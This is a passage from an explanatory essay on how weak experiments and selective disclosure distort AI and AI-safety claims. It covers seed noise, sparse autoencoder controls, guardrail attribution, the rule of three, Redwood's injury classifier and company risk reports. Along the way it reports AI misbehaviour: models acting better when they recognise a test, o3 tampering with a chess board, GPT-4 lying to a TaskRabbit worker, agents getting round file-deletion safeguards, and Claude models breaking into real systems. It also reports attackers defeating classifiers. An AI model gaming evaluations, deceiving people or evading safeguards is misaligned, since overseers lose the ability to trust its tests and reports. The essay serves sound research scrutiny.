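With a spread of 4.8 points, the best of 20 runs of R1-Distill would beat its average by about nine points, more than any model in the table gained on AIME 2024. The makers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but these disappeared. DeepScaleR's gain held up, at 8.3 points on AIME 2024 (with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 14) and about the same on AIME 2025.

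STILL-3 is a less clear case. Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement, but its six-point lead on AIME 2024 is larger than chance differences between seeds would usually produce. On AIME 2025 its lead was only 1.7 points, well within the noise. Running more seeds would not be enough to establish whether STILL-3 is better, because averaging over seeds reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the effect of which 30 questions are on the test.

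The choice of baseline also matters. Reinforcement learning raised one Qwen base model's score on MATH500 from 64.3% to 79.4%, but the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 82.9%. A paper could truthfully report a 15-point gain over the base model even though users already had a model that did better on that test.

Hardware and settings also affected the scores. One model's AIME 2024 result varied by up to eight points between computer clusters, and another model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with a different one. Scores also fell when answers had a shorter length limit or when the prompt left out the format a model was trained with. A baseline score copied from another paper may therefore come from quite different conditions.

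Some reported progress held up. OpenThinker, which learned from the written solutions of a stronger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, while the comparable Qwen model scored 12.3% and 7.3%. All of these are small models from 2025 or earlier, so the results aren't evidence against reinforcement learning in the much stronger systems of 2026. For small tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten seeds and reporting the average and spread. They also ask researchers to release their code, prompts and model outputs.

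### Negative controls for explanations

A baseline shows whether a method beats an alternative. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, often has no alternative method to compare against and no known right answer. Researchers can still run a negative control, a test in which the effect they are looking for cannot exist. If the method finds the effect anyway, its findings elsewhere are weak evidence that the effect is real.

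The best-known example comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of AI models need the same check. Researchers can replace a network's learned numbers with random ones and run the analysis again. Adebayo and colleagues did an early version of this in 2018 with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. Some maps still looked plausible after they randomized the network. A random network hasn't learned to recognize anything, so a map that hardly changes can't be showing what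 the original network had learned. It may, for instance, be tracing outlines in the picture.

The paper repeats the exercise by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal numbers, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe has some success even though the network has learned nothing, because random calculations still preserve some information about the words that went in. A probe's accuracy therefore shows something about training only if it exceeds the accuracy on a random network, and even then it doesn't show that the network uses the information.

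### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have recently applied such controls to the sparse autoencoder, one of the most popular tools for looking inside language models. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a single number may respond to many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the list x as a combination of a few features, each of which should stand for one idea. It calculates feature strengths z from x, rebuilds an approximation x̂ from them, and trains to minimize

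‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then usually have another language model describe each feature in words, and score how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. In many cases, especially with the larger models, features from the random copies got description scores similar to those from the trained models. In a stricter control, which replaced every word with fresh noise each time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance. So the scoring method could detect a complete absence of structure, but it couldn't distinguish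 what a model had learned from what was already in the text.

But the features in random copies mostly responded to one or a few specific words, while those in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect of features that represent more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues conclude that the standard scores are useful but insufficient, and they don't claim that the features of trained models are meaningless.

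In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. They either fixed those parts at random values or let them move only a limited distance from a random start, and they trained the rest as usual.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
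| Finding a given concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These gaps are small, but the "partly random" versions could still learn a good deal. In the most permissive one, a feature's direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its starting direction. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the measures are insensitive than that the fully trained tool learns nothing.

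Their experiment with artificial data is more damaging, because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with some features much more common than others. Four designs of sparse autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, and another design recovered three of the 3,200. A tool can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the right features, although its design makes a large difference to how many it finds.

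Sparse autoencoders have also lost to simple baselines in practical use. The AxBench benchmark tests how well researchers can steer a model, for instance by making it mention baseball in everything it writes. AxBench found that simple methods did better than sparse autoencoders and that asking the model in the prompt did best. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that this test underestimated sparse autoencoders. When Jørgensen and Hansen used texts that people had already tagged by subject to find and label the features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes little compute, but still did worse than prompting. They consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants a model to mention baseball.

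Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison raises questions about tuning, because they tried 20 steering strengths for each feature, whereas by their account AxBench had used one for all. They chose strengths on one part of the data and measured results on another, which guards against picking a strength that did well by chance. They also kept only features with promising preliminary scores, so the result shows what the tool can do with well-chosen features, but it doesn't show how the tool performs on any concept a user might name.

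Other researchers who value sparse autoencoders seem to accept the results from random networks but dispute what follows from them. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter summarizes several specialists' view that the findings are valid but partly due to the automatic description process. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using two of the measures in the standard test suite and found the others noisy when he repeated them with new seeds. By contrast, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, report that partly suppressing sparse autoencoder features gives more precise control over concepts than working on the original model directly.

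The defenders have a point, because an insensitive measure can fail to detect a good tool. But high scores on that measure then don't support the claims of earlier papers that relied on them. Someone who wants to use a particular feature, for example to detect deception, would need to show that it predicts or changes the model's behaviour better than a random control and a simple classifier.

### Which part deserves the credit

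Comparisons can also go wrong when researchers credit a system's whole result to its newest part. Developers often put a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful requests, in front of a language model that already refuses many of them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety tests usually count the filter's blocks and the model's refusals together.

Separating them is easy for whoever runs the test. When the filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so no refusal can belong to both. Zhang and colleagues counted the fixed messages and then used another language model to identify refusals among the remaining answers. The filter's share is

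filter's blocks / (filter's blocks + model's refusals).

They tested a text filter called WildGuard in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests at a time.

| What the filter could read | Filter's blocks | Model's refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
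| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can't occur in real use, since an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also supply the plain version. The row with the image can occur, and in it the filter did nothing. In a related test with images, one system refused all 100 requests and another refused 91. A filter that could read images produced 99 of the first system's refusals, while a text-only filter produced none of the second's.

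A high share still doesn't show that the filter prevented any harm, because the model might have refused the same requests by itself. To find out, researchers have to run the model without the filter. Zhang and colleagues did this with 100 undisguised text requests to the model Qwen3-VL-8B. The filter, WildGuard, blocked all 100, but only three had produced a harmful answer without a filter, so WildGuard prevented at most three harmful answers.

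The choice of filter mattered much more with Pixtral-12B, a less cautious model. Without a filter, 60% of the requests in images succeeded. A filter that could read images cut this to 2%, while two text-only filters left it at 59% and 61%. A buyer would need these figures for the model they plan to use, since a filter that is nearly redundant with one model can be essential with another.

The main experiment covers one filter and two models, and Zhang and colleagues thought of the analysis only after collecting the data. They then wrote down their predictions and confirmed them in 20 new test conditions. They also traced the unrealistic results to ordinary software. For a different defence, the largest measured benefit, a 63-point drop in successful attacks, shrank to a statistically insignificant 3 points once the defence could read only what the attacker had sent. The original testing code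 had a single field for the prompt, so it could not distinguish the disguised request from the plain one. Researchers who copied that code faithfully would have given the defence the plain request without noticing. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap in four other published testing programs.

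## Testing a claim that a failure will not happen

One good demonstration can show that a system can do something, but showing that it never does something harmful is much harder, because the harmful case may be one that nobody tried. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats this as a basic difference between safety research and most other work on AI. A success rate of 99.9% is excellent on most benchmarks, but a safety claim depends on what happens in the other 0.1% of cases.

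Weak experiments are also harder to notice when the claim is that a failure will not happen. The best possible result is zero failures, and a team can get it either by building a safe system or by not looking very hard. A team that wants to publish or release something has little reason to keep looking once it has that result.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can then ask how large p could be while still giving a clean run a 5% chance:

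(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would have been less than 5%.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
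|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | up to 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | up to 1 |

Running 3,000 tests without a failure can't rule out 1,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily uses. The true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone don't show that.

In Navaie's pilot study of ten papers on AI safety, none cited an independent check of its central claim. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 30% on the share of such papers that cite one, slightly above the exact figure of 26% because the approximation is rough for so few cases. Navaie used a different formula and got 27.8%. Even if the ten papers are typical, as many as a quarter of such papers could cite an independent check. The study also misses checks that other people published later, which the papers couldn't have cited.

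At the other extreme, aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To establish that by testing alone, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. They also have to rely on the design, such as backup systems and an analysis of how each part could fail. Navaie offers the aviation figure only as an analogy, because AI developers have no comparable accident records and often can't list the ways their systems might fail.

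### When tests don't resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same source as real uses. If a team writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times, its 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, for which the bound is 10%. Real users may also write in languages the testers didn't use, or hold much longer conversations. A developer who updates the system after testing has to start counting again, unless there is reason to think the update didn't matter.

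Hostile users are a bigger problem, because they don't choose their requests at random. A filter that misses one request in a million may still be easy to defeat if someone can work out what that request looks like. Researchers who expect such users have to search for failures deliberately and report how much effort the search took.

A language model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. When researchers edited one model's written reasoning to remove thoughts about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13% to 24%. If tests of such a model find no misbehaviour, that is mainly evidence of how it behaves in tests.

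In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler, an AI researcher, described an even harder case, so far hypothetical. A system with harmful aims might misbehave at random, but so rarely that it would probably pass testing and then fail at some point in wide use. If it failed once in 100,000 uses, 3,000 tests would have a 3% chance of catching a failure, while a million uses would produce about ten.

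### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Ziegler had just led an attempt at Redwood Research to build a system with an extremely low failure rate. The team wanted a program that, as far as they could tell, never produced a certain kind of output, whatever the input. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. Their program read three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth without introducing a physical injury to any character. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected any that seemed to contain an injury.

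The team improved the classifier by adversarial training, which means searching for a model's mistakes and training it on them:

1. They trained a first classifier on 166,210 story snippets that contractors had labelled. About 10% contained an injury.
2. Contractors wrote snippets with injuries that the classifier failed to notice. The team put 1,492 of the labelled results into the training data.
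3. A language model, GPT-3, reworded these snippets, and the team added 12,514 of the new versions after contractors had labelled them.
4. Contractors attacked the classifier again with a tool that suggested replacement words, which produced another 4,904 training examples.

The team trained a new classifier after each round. They removed one original snippet for each one they added, so a later classifier couldn't do better just by having more data.

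The team set the classifiers to reject any sentence with an estimated chance of describing an injury above about 0.2%. This discarded more than half of the proposed sentences, but raters liked the remaining ones about as much as unfiltered text. The team also tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The first and final classifiers each missed two of the injuries.

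Adversarial training therefore made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The miss rate was low mainly because the cutoff was strict. Crediting the training would be the same mistake as crediting a guardrail for refusals by the model behind it. Even a test this large leaves a lot of uncertainty, since two misses in 100,033 snippets are compatible with a true rate of about 63 in a million.

Deliberate attacks did become harder. The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find an injury that the classifier missed.

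| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the word-replacement tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they fall far short of the aim. A determined person could still defeat the final classifier in under an hour.

Ziegler and colleagues wrote in their NeurIPS 2022 paper that adversarial training "did not eliminate failures completely". Redwood's blog post about the results was more enthusiastic and described the work as progress towards techniques that might make AI systems substantially less likely to deceive their developers.

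On 17 September 2022, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), published a correction titled *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that "the tone of our original blog post was too positive" and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had achieved. The team also added a notice to the original post.

The correction included new evidence. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a team member had written a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to let it through. The classifier had also learned little from its adversarial training. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-back set of the contractors' tool-assisted snippets as free of injury, although most of them described an injury.

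dmz suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. If so, the doubled attack times partly measure how familiar the attacks were, which is a problem of construct validity. The contractors had also been looking for the wrong failures. The team had asked them to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had cut a throat the day before. The classifier got little practice with the gross failures that mattered most.

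dmz gives the project's "limited success" as the reason for the correction, and doesn't name a particular event that prompted it. No rival laboratory had refuted the work, but a reader had asked under the original post whether the project had really worked, since finding a failure took only twice as much effort as before. In August, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes. The team had also run its follow-up experiments, and four people gave detailed comments on the text of the correction.

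The correction's author said that the team also hadn't shown that adversarial training can't work, because poor training choices could explain the failures. The classifier was small, and the team had updated it only once while collecting the final round of attacks.

Admitting the mistake doesn't seem to have hurt Redwood's standing among its readers. On the forum LessWrong, the correction received 143 points and the original report 142. Oliver Habryka, who had commented on the draft, later praised the correction and said he thought Redwood had made no similar errors since. But LessWrong is a favourable place to admit a mistake because its readers care about safety, and Ziegler didn't need to persuade a conference to accept the correction.

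### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Machine unlearning means trying to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as information that would help someone make a weapon. Researchers often test it by asking the model questions on the subject before and after. If the model's score falls to the level of guessing, they may report that the knowledge is gone.

A low score on this test doesn't show that a model has lost the knowledge, because a model that still contains it but has stopped using it to answer that sort of question will also score badly. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an evaluation designed to distinguish these cases. It found that models could regain 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so the methods had mostly suppressed the knowledge instead of removing it.

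They also found a reason why other evaluations might be too optimistic. Some researchers teach a model new facts for the experiment and then try to remove them. These facts seem harder to recover after unlearning than facts from the model's original training, which are the ones developers need to remove.

Suppression can still be useful if it stops casual users from getting dangerous answers. But researchers who suppress knowledge can claim only that it is harder to reach, and whether that is true depends on who is trying. Published defences for AI systems have often failed against testers who knew how the defences worked.

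### Attacks that look more serious than they are

Researchers can also make the opposite error and report a danger that their experiments don't establish. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that the field judges attacks too leniently. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system much less useful.

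Some of this difference is justified. A paper that reports an attack needs only one real failure, whereas a paper that reports a defence claims that a whole class of failures won't happen. But one failure doesn't show that the attack is a practical threat, because the attack may need access that no outsider has or work only with settings that no company uses. Zhang cites one review that found a kind of privacy attack was weaker than earlier papers had suggested, and another that found weak controls in many papers on a different kind.

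Zhang also counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another 15 surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1. Among the papers from security conferences, about twice as many were on attacks as on defences, while slightly more of those from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR were on defences.

The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are included. One of the 16 cites 172 attack papers and only five defence papers, and another cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before duplicates are removed, the ratio across all 16 is 1.4. It would drop to 1.1 without the first review and rise to 1.9 without the second. More importantly, a count of papers can't show whether any of them contain exaggerated claims. The evidence for exaggeration comes from the reviews that examined how researchers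 had tested their attacks.

A young field may also have good reason to publish many attacks first, because nobody can defend a system without knowing how it fails. Zhang accepts this for some subjects but points out that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when several kinds of attack were already well understood. Companies may have working defences that they keep private, in which case the published research makes deployed systems look less protected than they are.

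### Whether AI systems scheme

Some of the most alarming experiments on AI concern scheming, in which an AI secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this research repeats mistakes psychologists made in the 1970s when they tried to teach sign language to apes.

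The ape language researchers relied on striking anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. Nobody had worked out how often such a combination would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Funding for the research collapsed after he published this.

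Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in several well-known studies of scheming:

- In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test that blocks bots. A researcher had suggested using the site, and had also done the browsing because the model couldn't.
- One study told models to give wrong answers to questions on dangerous subjects, and compared them with models told to answer correctly. The first group did worse, and the study presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities. The result is equally consistent with models simply following instructions.
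- Another study reported that models cheat at chess, but its definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

Summerfield and colleagues also suggest a control for experiments in which a model resists being shut down. These experiments often tell the model to finish a task no matter what and also to let itself be switched off, so it can't fully obey both instructions. Researchers could create the same conflict in a harmless setting, for example by telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If it wavers just as often, then inconsistent handling of conflicting instructions explains the shutdown result without supposing that models want to survive. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments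 because the risk from scheming could be serious, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers agreed with much of this, but argued that controls are essential mainly for claims about how likely a model is to misbehave, since anyone can make a model do almost anything by telling it to. He thought they matter less when researchers are looking for exceptions to a claim that the model always follows its rules, because a single clear violation disproves it. He also defended describing models in terms of beliefs and aims, since a model can play a character that has them, and said his team had been open about how artificial its scenarios were.

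If a developer claims that a model will never blackmail anyone, one case of blackmail in a contrived story refutes the claim as stated. But that case doesn't show how often the model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, and the experiment had no control that would let readers treat it as a forecast.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) accept most of the criticisms and respond by looking for evidence outside the laboratory. They collected more than 183,420 records of conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X, and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. In some, programming agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9 times over the period, compared with 1.7 times for posts discussing the subject.

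These incidents happened in real use, so they are not products of an artificial test. However, the 698 include behaviour that Shaffer Shane and colleagues call "scheming-related", such as ignoring an instruction without hiding it. An agent that deletes the wrong files may also have made an ordinary mistake, and a screenshot is rarely enough to tell. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the incidents, because people post surprising conversations far more often than dull ones and nobody knows the total number of conversations. Part of the increase could come from people giving more work to AI agents.

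## Reading a developer's claim that its model is safe

Redwood Research could correct its claim about the injury classifier without losing a customer. Companies that sell AI models have more at stake, because a finding that a model is dangerous can delay or prevent its launch.

These companies make safety claims in three main kinds of document. In a safety framework, a company sets out in advance which abilities or behaviour it would treat as dangerous and how it would respond. A system card accompanies a new model and gives the model's results on the company's tests. In a risk report, the company draws on tests, safeguards and experience to argue how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2026).

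Risk reports are the newest of the three. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released a trial version in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one by two people inside the company, including Daniel Ziegler, who had led Redwood's injury project.

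### What the company controls

Unlike an academic, who has to persuade reviewers with nothing to gain from the result, a company can publish a system card without anyone's approval. It picks the tests, decides when to stop testing, and holds the records that could prove it wrong. It also sets its own danger thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to two of them since the previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, but a reader has to compare the old and new versions to know whether "below the threshold" still means the same thing.

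Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. Benton had inside knowledge and was about to join METR, but the claim is one person's testimony, not a measurement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has answered such criticism by listing safety measures that cost the company money, including strict filters on biology questions and the delayed release of the Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the measures were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

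Anthropic has also published facts that count against it. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against misuse for known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists errors that include a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have left these out. The commercial incentive is a reason to ask for the evidence, but it doesn't make the conclusion false.

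### The claims that are hardest to check

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argued in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026) that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. In most of machine learning, researchers expect more openness as a claim becomes more important. Vishwarupe and colleagues think the reverse is often true of safety claims about the most capable models, and they call this an "evidential inversion".

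Vishwarupe and colleagues count a statement as a safety claim if it asserts that a model is safe enough or adequately protected and is likely to influence governments, technical standards or buyers. A benchmark score alone doesn't qualify, but it does once it is used to argue that a company may release the model. They give an invented example of each of five common types of claim, along with what an outsider would need to check it. A "red team" is a group of testers who try to make a model misbehave.

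| Example of a claim | What an outsider would need | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful requests | The requests, the judging instructions, the scoring rules and the exact model version | The requests, the instructions to raters and the reason for the pass mark |
| Training cut toxic answers by 80% | The original model, the training settings, the program that scored answers during training, and the test procedure | The scoring program and the test procedure |
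| An outside red team found no dangerous help with weapons | The testing protocol, the danger threshold and the reasons for it, and the scope of the test | The protocol and the reasons for the threshold |
| The model refuses 99% of attempts to defeat its safeguards | The attempts, the written principles used in training, the scoring guide and the model version | The attempts and the scoring guide |
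| The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, the method, the assessors' qualifications and the scoring criteria | A clear method and any independent access |

If a developer reports a 94% refusal rate without the requests it used, a reader can't tell whether the testers asked bluntly for a bomb recipe or disguised the question as a real attacker would. If the report also omits the model version, the reader can't tell whether the company tested the model it released. And if a filter sat in front of the model, the filter could account for most of the refusals.

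Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers score companies on how much they reveal about their models, as evidence that disclosure is poor. The average score was 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about the model itself, and no major developer adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, a reader can't rule out contamination for any score in a system card.

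These figures show that companies disclose little, but not that disclosure falls as the stakes rise, because the index scores companies and not individual claims. The evidence that it does fall is a table in which Vishwarupe and colleagues rate reproducibility from "high" for ordinary image classification to "near zero" for a conclusion about systemic risk. They describe sources for these ratings but didn't count how many claims of each type anyone could rerun. Some of this drop in reproducibility would remain even if every company were completely open, because a judgement about catastrophe combines tests, security arrangements and guesses about the future, and nobody can rerun that as they would rerun an accuracy test.

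Vishwarupe and colleagues' best example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. They chose it because it was the most cooperative disclosure they could find. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and both the UK AI Security Institute and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the model independently. But Anthropic had redacted important parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the tests behind the safety claims.

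Rerunning a test wouldn't be enough, as the argument test showed. Critics found the cues in that test only because they had the questions. Access to the materials of a safety test would likewise let someone investigate what else could have produced the score.

### When the evidence itself is dangerous

Some evidence about a model's safety would do harm if it were public. For example, a good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon contains hard questions about building one, along with the right answers.

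Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this but answer that a company can keep evidence from the public while showing it to a few qualified people. Medical ethics boards read patients' records in confidence, and security researchers routinely report a software flaw privately before announcing it. If a company can't allow even a confidential inspection, Vishwarupe and colleagues want it to make a weaker claim.

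Companies also withhold more than the danger of publishing justifies. Weapons questions and working attacks are risky to publish, but a company can safely disclose the assessors' qualifications, the exact model version and the number of tests. It can usually also explain why it chose a particular threshold without revealing dangerous details.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can rarely tell these from safety reasons. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast may see the redactions as a safety measure, but they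 also protect Anthropic from its competitors.

The redactions affected what the public could conclude. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a large speedup of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate but concealed how close that estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

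This supports Vishwarupe and colleagues' answer, because a confidential review revealed a doubt that the public text had left out. But the public still can't see the evidence, and now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### Models that recognise a test

Even full access to a test can't settle a safety claim if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues concluded in the *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues, that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct", partly because models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". An invented company name or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave can reveal to a model that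 it is being tested.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this weakens a clean result. Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and the model recognises a share r of them. It behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves with probability p, as it would in real use. Only the n(1 − r) unrecognised tests can then reveal anything, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about

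p ≤ 3 / [n(1 − r)].

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound on misbehaviour in real use after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | No bound |

Developers don't know how often a model recognises that it is being tested. They can look for remarks about testing in its written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without its reasoning mentioning it. Running more tests of the same kind helps only if the model doesn't recognise some of them.

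In the experiment described earlier, one model misbehaved nearly twice as often without its thoughts about testing, which is a reason not to assume that a model that recognises tests will behave equally well outside them. It might, though, and recognising a test isn't evidence of bad intentions. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes. The same issue was METR's main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the company's assessment of its alignment, but otherwise found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

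*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from that letter.

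The company's explanation has some merit, since a model that believes it is attacking a practice target may not attack a real one. But if a model's bad behaviour in a test is weak evidence about real use because the model believed it was being tested, then good behaviour under the same belief is weak evidence too.

### Anthropic's claim about misalignment in July 2026

In its August report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Its previous rating had been "very low". The argument has eight parts:

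1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do great harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations has a low expected harm.
5. Safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from the second and fourth kinds of problem.
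6. They are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from misalignment that is both unnoticed and present everywhere.
7. Anthropic has considered the important ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

The third part matters a lot because Anthropic admits in the sixth that the safeguards might not work if the third is wrong. Anthropic supports the third part with four arguments. It judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and, separately, on its assessment of the current ones. The other two arguments, based on experience with adversarially designed training and on how Anthropic trained these models, each lead it to the weaker judgment of "somewhat unlikely".

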